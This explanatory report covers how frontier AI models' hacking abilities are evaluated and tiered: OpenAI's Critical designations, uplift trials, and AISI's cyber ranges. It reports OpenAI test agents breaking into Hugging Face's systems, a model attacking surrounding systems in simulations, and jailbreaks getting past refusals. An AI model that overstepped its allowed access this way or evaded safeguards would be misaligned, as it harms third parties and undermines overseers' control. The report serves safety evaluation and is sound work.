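OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, when it applied the tier to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming. It did so as a precaution, meaning that the safeguards took effect without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The next month, the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 Thinking also received High safeguards. Its system card (a report on a model's tests and protections) lists enforcement against individual users and trust-based access among them. OpenAI also trains models to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse.

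In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argued that the model fell short of Critical. The strongest versions, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and develop parts of exploits, but in testing they could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. This reasoning fits Irregular's rule, because the models had some but not all of the necessary abilities. However, it relies on a failure, which is weaker evidence than a success, because a better set-up or a larger budget might have changed the result.

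On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the preceding days and expert assessments but gives no scores. Outsiders could read the threshold and the conclusion, but they could not check the evidence and reasoning that linked the two.

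"Cannot rule out" is a lower standard of proof than "meets". If a company moves a model to a higher tier only when it is sure that the model meets the threshold, weak or saturated tests leave the model in the lower tier. If it moves the model whenever it can't rule the threshold out, the same tests put the model in the higher tier. The second policy is safer, and it gives the company a reason to improve its tests, because only better evidence can lift the restrictions.

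The announcement immediately led OpenAI to introduce isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). The company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet these requirements and began monitoring Astra's written reasoning in all agentic uses, including training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

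The tier was only one cause of the other restrictions that summer. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards.

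OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and this time it published some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this second test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

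The expert-led assessments matched the threshold more closely. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's restrictions and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded from the combined evidence that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI still had to make two inferences. First, the benchmarks mainly concern known flaws, while the tier concerns unknown ones. Second, the tier requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, while the assessments OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge that the skill would transfer to other critical systems. That judgement seems sound, since browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended software.

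The designation required OpenAI to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful action that nobody had authorised. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past Astra's refusals, and the refusal rate does not measure how many of those the other layers of protection would stop. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. That decision was separate from the choice of tier, and it also lacked a published numerical standard.

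Two days later, OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra (*Safety overview*, 2026). It initially limited the model's hacking abilities to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and planned to give vetted users more of these abilities through a programme called Daybreak. In November it added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing flaws that it offers to trusted defenders. At the Critical tier, OpenAI has mainly responded by controlling who can use the hacking abilities, while continuing to sell the model.

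GPT-6.2 followed in November, and both versions, Astra and Sol, met the Critical threshold, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on flaws in V8 and Chrome disclosed between June and August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5% and the older GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%.

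Irregular also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI still placed the model at Critical. The decision is defensible because the threshold requires success against hardened systems, not against every defence, but it depends heavily on what counts as "hardened".

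OpenAI made GPT-6.2 refuse more high-risk requests by default, and it acknowledges that this hinders some legitimate security research. Infobae attributes the change to the models' hacking ability. The system card, as thezvi quotes it, gives the more specific reason that the models had become easier to jailbreak than their predecessor. If so, OpenAI acted when it did because jailbreak tests had shown a weakness, which mattered because of the models' risk tier.

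### A classified benchmark in the United States

Companies choose their own tiers and decide for themselves when a model has reached one. But Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires US federal agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of advanced models. That process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

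The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, notes that the agencies also had to design a voluntary programme for developers to work with the government before release. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before wider distribution, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. The government can also help choose "trusted partners" who receive early access.

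This arrangement could tie a designation to a score more tightly than any company's framework does, because one process covers both the benchmark and the threshold. Secrecy also prevents developers from training their models on the benchmark's tasks. But outsiders can't check whether the benchmark measures the right abilities or the threshold is sensible. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the government could widen or narrow the scope of its review without telling the public. The consequences are also milder than those of a company tier. The government gets early access to a covered model if the developer agrees, while OpenAI's Critical tier requires safeguards during development.

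### What a published score can settle

GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 31.5% on the recent V8 and Chrome flaws. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. A 50% threshold for Critical would include the model based on ExploitBench but not on the other two tests. A 30% threshold would include it on all three, but the classification would still depend on which flaws the testers picked and how many tokens they allowed.

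Later evidence supports the distinction OpenAI drew between its models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a hard simulated network that both Astra models completed in every uninterrupted run and GPT-5.6 Sol never completed. However, Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the Astra models a head start. The institute published these results in December, after OpenAI had made both Critical designations.

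The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to base tier decisions on several kinds of evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to be enough. It suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher access within a system, and autonomously attacking hardened targets. It also admits that nobody yet knows which combination of results is sufficient. Companies have to answer that question, at least implicitly, every time they assign a tier, and Irregular's sufficient sets are meant to answer it.

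No published score determines a risk tier by itself, even in hacking, where a program can check each success. Companies could make their judgement much easier to examine by publishing the sets of abilities they consider sufficient for a tier, and the success rate and budget they require for each ability.

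## Testing whether a model helps novices attack

Several of the companies' tiers depend on how much a model helps a person with limited skill, which tests of a model hacking alone don't measure. Researchers measure this help directly in uplift trials. Chatbots from 2024 and 2025 gave small and mostly uncertain benefits in these trials. Within months of a trial by the US research organisation RAND, an AI agent solved all of that trial's tasks with almost no human help.

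### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people whose skill they know and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups attempt the same tasks with ordinary tools such as search engines, and one group also has the model. Uplift is the difference in success:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 20 of 50 novices complete an attack with the model and 10 of 50 complete it with search alone, the uplift is 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points. The comparison group needs search tools because a real attacker already has them.

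Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box. The strongest teams had brought the agents, so comparing teams with and without them would mistake the teams' own skill for help from the agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest in which 73% of 120 AI-agent teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The agents' advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits the idea that AI helps weaker hackers most, but the gap may partly reflect who entered with an agent because nobody had assigned the teams at random.

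Randomised trials can still mismeasure uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools after hours, which would make the measured uplift too small. Volunteers may also give up after an hour when a criminal would keep trying for weeks. The standard recommends paying participants in a way that gives them something like a real attacker's motivation.

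### Why a benchmark score can't replace a trial

Uplift depends on what people can do without the model and on how well they use it. In an invented example, model A solves 60% of a set of tasks alone. Novices solve 50% with a search engine and 55% with A, so A's uplift is 5 points. On a harder set, model B solves only 40% alone, but novices improve from 5% to 35% with its help, so its uplift is 30 points, six times A's.

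*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) therefore compares four groups on computer-based biology tasks: experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and the models alone. The comparison shows how much AI helps novices and whether novices using a model perform worse than the model alone.

The results also depend on the participants' skill. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) combines automated tests with studies in which experts work with the model. Experts are good at finding a model's limits, but their results can't show how much a less skilled person would gain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Amazon's own safety framework calls for uplift studies to determine "material uplift", a term the framework doesn't define.

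### RAND's trial with chatbots

The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants were novices, and others were technical users, including people with some background in security. They had eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

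The challenges formed three complete attack chains. On the easiest, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among technical users. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced differences that large.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain such a result can be. Suppose 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that their completion rates were 48% and 30%. The standard error of the difference would be:

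√(0.48 × 0.52 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) ≈ 0.107

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −3 to +39 points. A trial of this size could therefore miss a large effect. To detect a true 18-point gain 80% of the time, researchers would need about 110 novices in each group.

A statistically insignificant uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. If a company had defined "material uplift" as 20 points, the result in this example could not rule it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends studying how AI changes people's behaviour instead of treating uplift as a single yes-or-no question. A company still has to make a yes-or-no decision about a tier, but an estimate with its margin of error is a better basis for that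 decision than a finding of "not significant".

Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Among people who completed a challenge, novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI and technical users 1.4 times faster. These differences were also insignificant, and they cover only the people who finished, who may not be typical of their groups.

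Refusals probably reduced the uplift. Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured what ordinary users could get from models with safeguards. An attacker with a good jailbreak might get more, so a company that wants to know what a model could enable without safeguards should run the trial on a version that doesn't refuse.

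### Other studies of human hackers

In an earlier Meta study with a weaker design, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a Hack The Box challenge without a language model, then an hour using Llama 3 405B on a different challenge of similar difficulty. With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

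Because everyone used the model second, participants could apply what they had learned in the first hour, which might have exaggerated the model's benefit. On the other hand, some may have been short of time because the second session ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but they could have removed much of the learning effect by randomly choosing which half of the participants used the model first.

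*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found somewhat clearer evidence of a benefit. It studied "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on code written by others, by having 38 novices make 101 attempts at eight tasks. Participants with code from mid-2025 models progressed 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps is more sensitive than counting completed attacks, because it also captures progress by people who never finish. But an extra step may not help an attacker who still can't complete the attack.

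A second analysis, which combined the effects from each task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen participant with AI code would outperform one without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no difference. Among people who completed tasks both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

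These studies suggest that chatbots up to mid-2025 helped novices a little and experts less, though none measured the effect precisely.

### An agent solves the same challenges

RAND then tried its challenges on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees totaled less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. A person had to intervene only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

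The earlier result became outdated so quickly because agents began doing the task in place of the person. A novice with a chatbot has to ask the right question, understand the answer, type the commands and notice when something has gone wrong. A novice who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, and cannot retry, completes the attack only about 11% of the time. With an agent, the novice only has to install it and describe the goal. If 90% of novices can do that and the agent always succeeds, the success rate is 90%.

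The agent in RAND's comparison also used newer models, so two things changed at once. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, by Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), holds the models constant. The researchers studied 41 of the 95 competitors at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Participants could use an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5, and the researchers ran autonomous agents with the same three models on the same challenges.

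The best agent used Sonnet 4.5 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100. With the much weaker Haiku 3.5, the same agent scored only 1,100, so removing the person helped only when the model was good enough. The comparison with the human teams isn't perfectly fair, because the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and the participants were mostly undergraduates.

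The chat logs show that many participants did little more than pass commands and output between the model and the computer. Participants most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, although they had expected to work through problems step by step with the model. The median time between the model suggesting a command and the participant sending back its output was 23 seconds, and participants almost never rejected a command.

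Participants who were good at using AI still did much better than those who were not. Among those who reported little hacking knowledge but considerable experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those who reported neither hacking knowledge nor AI experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. An uplift trial should therefore record participants' skill with AI as well as at hacking, because a novice attacker may be very good at using AI.

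RAND's follow-up has a gap too, because the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices. Sperisen and colleagues concede that some non-technical people may find Claude Code daunting to install, but they expect this barrier to fall, partly because chatbots can help. The gap probably doesn't change the conclusion. In the first trial, almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without a chatbot. If only half of novices could install the agent and it then worked every time, the uplift on those chains would still be close to 50 percentage points.

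One model also used progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a danger for organisations that only partly repair their systems after an attack. Evaluators should also reset targets between runs, or a later model may get credit for an earlier one's work.

Agents also change how a company should test for uplift. The company can first run an agent on the tasks with simple prompts, which takes hours, whereas RAND's trial took months. If the agent succeeds, a novice who can start it probably will too, so the company has little need for a trial. If the agent fails, a trial is still useful because a person and a model together may succeed where the model alone does not.

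### Exercises without defenders

A sceptic could object that all these exercises make attacking too easy, because nobody watches the target network, blocks suspicious connections or disconnects a compromised machine. An expert would try to stay hidden, but a novice may not notice that an agent is setting off alarms. Success in a network without defenders would then be weak evidence of success against a company with a security team.

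Sperisen and colleagues largely accept this point. They argue that evaluators now need targets with defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because agents can already handle the simpler exercises. Such tests are much more complex and expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. When Anthropic tested older models on simulated networks, it also described how AI attackers perform against actively defended networks as a question for further research.

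Defenders can use AI too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that people became significantly better at detecting intrusions in network data when they worked with a language model. A trial that gives AI only to the attackers doesn't measure this benefit to defenders. Researchers could instead compare a condition where neither side has AI with one where both do, which would be closer to a world where anyone can use the model.

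The objection weakens the novice result but doesn't refute it. If defenders stopped half of all attacks, a novice success rate of 90% would fall to 45%, still far above the near-zero rate without AI. Many real targets also have no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think it's reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. But this doesn't show that novices can break into the hardened targets named in some companies' tiers.

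### Skill as the barrier

The novice tier assumes that a lack of skill holds many attackers back. Suppose 10,000 novices and 100 experts each attempt an attack, and 1% of the novices and 90% of the experts succeed. That makes 100 successful attacks by novices and 90 by experts. A model that raised the novices' success rate to 10% would add 900 successful attacks, while one that made every expert succeed would add only 10. Small gains for novices can matter more than large gains for experts, if the novices want to attack and have the necessary money and equipment.

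In RAND's first trial, AI may have helped some novices simply by encouraging them to continue, which suggests that lack of skill isn't the only barrier. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise companies' security teams to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Agents also make an attacker's own skill a poorer guide to the danger. Anthropic describes a state-sponsored spying operation from November 2025 in which the attacker had Claude Code try to break into targets around the world with little human intervention. The attacker used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers in Anthropic's data, yet the operation received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. The attacker was no novice, so the case doesn't show what beginners can do. But if an agent does nearly all the work, a beginner and an expert who give it the same goal should get similar results.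 A test of novice uplift then becomes almost the same as a test of autonomous operation.

The trial is most informative when the attacker mainly lacks skill. A gang that has skilled hackers but not enough of them would gain mainly from the time a model saves, and so might a surveillance agency with trained analysts. A trial that measures only whether novices complete a task would miss that gain.

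## Testing whether a model can attack a network on its own

When an agent does nearly all the work of an attack, evaluators mainly need to know whether it can finish alone. They test this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, the best model completed one of the AI Security Institute's ranges in three out of ten attempts. In December, the institute reported that two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they finished.

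### Why single tasks are not enough

An intruder has to carry out many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. A password stolen from one machine may open a second, where a configuration file gives the address of a third. A CTF usually presents one contained problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose its next target or recover after breaking something. According to Irregular, models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors.

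Hack The Box saw a similar gap at a contest it held in April 2025. Teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 easy, one-step challenges, performing about as well as 403 human teams, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The human teams did far better on the final multi-step challenges. These figures come from Hack The Box, which was launching a range for testing agents at the time.

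Small differences in reliability become large ones over a long operation. If an attack has 32 steps and allows no retries, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step finishes about 3% of the time, while one with a 99% chance finishes about 72% of the time. The two models would look fairly similar on a chart of single-task scores. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so evaluators need full runs to see how well a model notices and corrects its failures.

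AISI first adapted public CTFs and later built its own ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the CTFs were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

### How a range works

To build a range, evaluators set up virtual machines with different operating systems, connect them in a realistic layout and sometimes add defensive software. In its earlier ranges, AISI also planted a series of weaknesses leading from the model's starting point to the goal.

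The Last Ones, for example, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model has to complete 32 steps to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to combine reconnaissance, exploitation, theft of login credentials, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

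The model has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. It reasons about what to do, runs a command, reads the output, and then repeats the cycle. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software condenses the earlier parts of the run.

A run counts as complete only if the model reaches the final objective. Evaluators also record partial progress. On The Last Ones, they either count completed steps or group the 32 steps into nine milestones. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and had never finished. A pass-or-fail score would not have distinguished it from a model that completed no steps.

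Partial scores can mislead too. Counting steps gives a quick scan the same credit as hours of reverse engineering. A model that gets stuck early also never attempts the later steps, so a low score may reflect a single missing skill. This happened on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

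### The first completed ranges

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven unfinished runs stopped after about 18 steps on average. The same model succeeded on 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level CTFs, so its score on hard single tasks would have been a poor guide to how often it could finish an operation.

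AISI concluded from this that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had given it access to the network. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expected a higher limit to improve the result.

The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With only ten runs per version, chance could easily explain the gap between the two versions. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI as saying that no model had done this before. Gains on both ranges make a real improvement more likely than either gain would alone.

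Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, has also completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or control who uses it. The agencies that tested Kimi K3 found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it never ran code of its choice, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. A model can therefore finish a simulated attack without the advanced exploit-writing skill described in companies' highest risk tiers, presumably because some simulated networks have easier ways in.

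### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI designed its next major range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. AISI did not deliberately include a route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC's review found no complete route either.

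Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the network's three separate sections, for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own user accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

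Each model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no login credentials for the company's systems. AISI told it to take control of the research section by obtaining the password hash of the main administrator account, and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash itself.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had tested three OpenAI models.

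| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

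The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models do such research in its ranges before, and took it as a sign of greater autonomy. The range itself may partly explain the change, because a model needs less original research when the designers have planted a weakness.

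### Conditions that helped the models

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user can get from the public versions. An organisation assessing its near-term risk of attack also needs to know how well the safeguards work.

A mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no credentials. Mathur reports that AISI calls this "assumed compromise". The December results are therefore weak evidence of how often the models could have broken in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test the models from one starting position outside it and one inside.

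AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features on the target, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login secrets, because the features didn't work well in the nested virtual machines it used. The target's systems also ran with patches from before September 2026. Either gap may have left open a method of attack that a fully protected network would have blocked.

The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Many companies use cloud services to manage logins and security, and Zero Energy provides no evidence about attacks on those services. But the models also had fewer opportunities, because there were no employees to deceive or forgotten servers to exploit. The NCSC notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive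 Capabilities*.

The goal was also narrow. The models had to obtain one administrator's password hash, whereas a criminal seeking a ransom would still have to find valuable data and steal or encrypt it. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

### The missing defenders

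In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has only part of this. It ran automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI investigated the alerts or disconnected compromised machines. The Last Ones was easier still, because AISI didn't penalise models for actions that would have set off alerts.

The length of the runs gives a rough idea of how much a security team could matter. A team that expelled the attacker within five hours would have stopped all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. A team that needed a full day would have been too late in at least half of them, but would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's slower runs. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection only helps if they respond in time. As models get faster, organisations with slow security teams lose much of that protection.

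The ability to stay hidden may also be improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. On evasion, they scored 52% and 51%. Irregular tested these skills separately, so the scores don't show how either model would do against a working security team. But they suggest that AISI's range left out one of the models' weaker areas.

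### How AISI and the NCSC interpret the result

AISI says readers should treat its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Better software around the models, a larger budget or a person steering them could all improve the results. AISI also believes the models can probably do more than it has reported, because of the new behaviour it observed.

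The NCSC published its own assessment the same day. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But he warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

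The two assessments are compatible, because AISI is describing what the models can do and Haigh is advising organisations that may have defenders. AISI's result is a "floor" in the sense that more money or better tools would be unlikely to make the models worse. But the router mistake and the disabled protections made the target easier than AISI had designed it to be, so the success rate could well be below 100% on a corrected version.

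Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. The companies most at risk don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two sets of UK security standards. The lack of proof that models can compromise hardened organisations doesn't show that a company with unpatched servers and unmonitored alerts is safe.

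### Tiers when a new test falls on first use

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress still outpaced them. When AISI first used the range, it found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, could solve it.

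The result is still useful for assigning tiers because it clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, from the two Astra models, which OpenAI rates Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI says this supports OpenAI's Critical designations. But the range can't show how far above the threshold the Astra models are, and their completion rates don't distinguish them from each other. They do differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of its predecessor's median time and cost about two fifths as much.

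Critical is OpenAI's highest tier, so all models that reach it will receive the same label, however capable they are. A model that needs two days to break into a small network and one that could break into hundreds of large networks in an hour would both be Critical. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing how long the attack took, how much it cost and what type of target it was tested on alongside the tier, or by adding higher tiers before they need them.

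A finding that a model falls below a tier also goes out of date quickly, because the same model may succeed a few months later with better tools or a larger budget. Developers would be safer setting a date for retesting. A newer model needs its own test, and a range that takes five months to build may be too easy by the time it's ready.

The safeguards may only delay attackers. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the most advanced ones, and he expects open models to reach roughly Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027. OpenAI's restrictions on who can use Astra's hacking skills won't apply to a similar model that anyone can download. Defenders can use the delay to patch systems and remove unnecessary internet connections, as the NCSC advises, so the tier can be valuable even if its restrictions only work for a few months.

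### A final objective that a program can check

Evaluators can use ranges this way because a program can verify the final objective. In Zero Energy, a model succeeded if it submitted the correct password hash, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The hash served the same purpose as a flag in a CTF, and a model has practically no chance of guessing one. Without it, evaluators would have had to judge success from each run's record. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, far more text than a reviewer could reasonably read every time.

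An objective of this kind is especially important when evaluators haven't built a known attack route into the network. The Last Ones has 32 known steps, so evaluators can give credit for each. In Zero Energy, nobody had a list of the necessary steps, but evaluators could recognise a successful attack by its result. A test of new kinds of attack needs to be scored this way because the model may use a method the evaluators never considered.

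Like a flag, a correct hash doesn't show how the model obtained it. The program would accept a correct hash from a model that had exploited the router mistake, which AISI's review had missed. But evaluators don't have to debate whether the model reached the goal, as they might with a simulated population built to test surveillance.

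## Applying the difficulty method to privacy attacks

Evaluators who test hacking can plant a flag and write a solution before the test begins, but researchers who test deanonymization have to find real people whose identities they already know, then work out which of them are hard to identify. The most detailed attempt so far is a February 2026 study by Lermen and colleagues. Besides the test on 338 Hacker News users, it includes larger matching tests with enough data to try drawing a difficulty curve like those used for hacking.

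### The four stages of a matching attack

In 2008, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method compared tables of ratings and gave more weight to rarely rated films, but it couldn't process ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues kept the structure of this attack and used language models for most of the work. In their main matching test, which has four stages, they start from a person's LinkedIn profile and look for that person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users.

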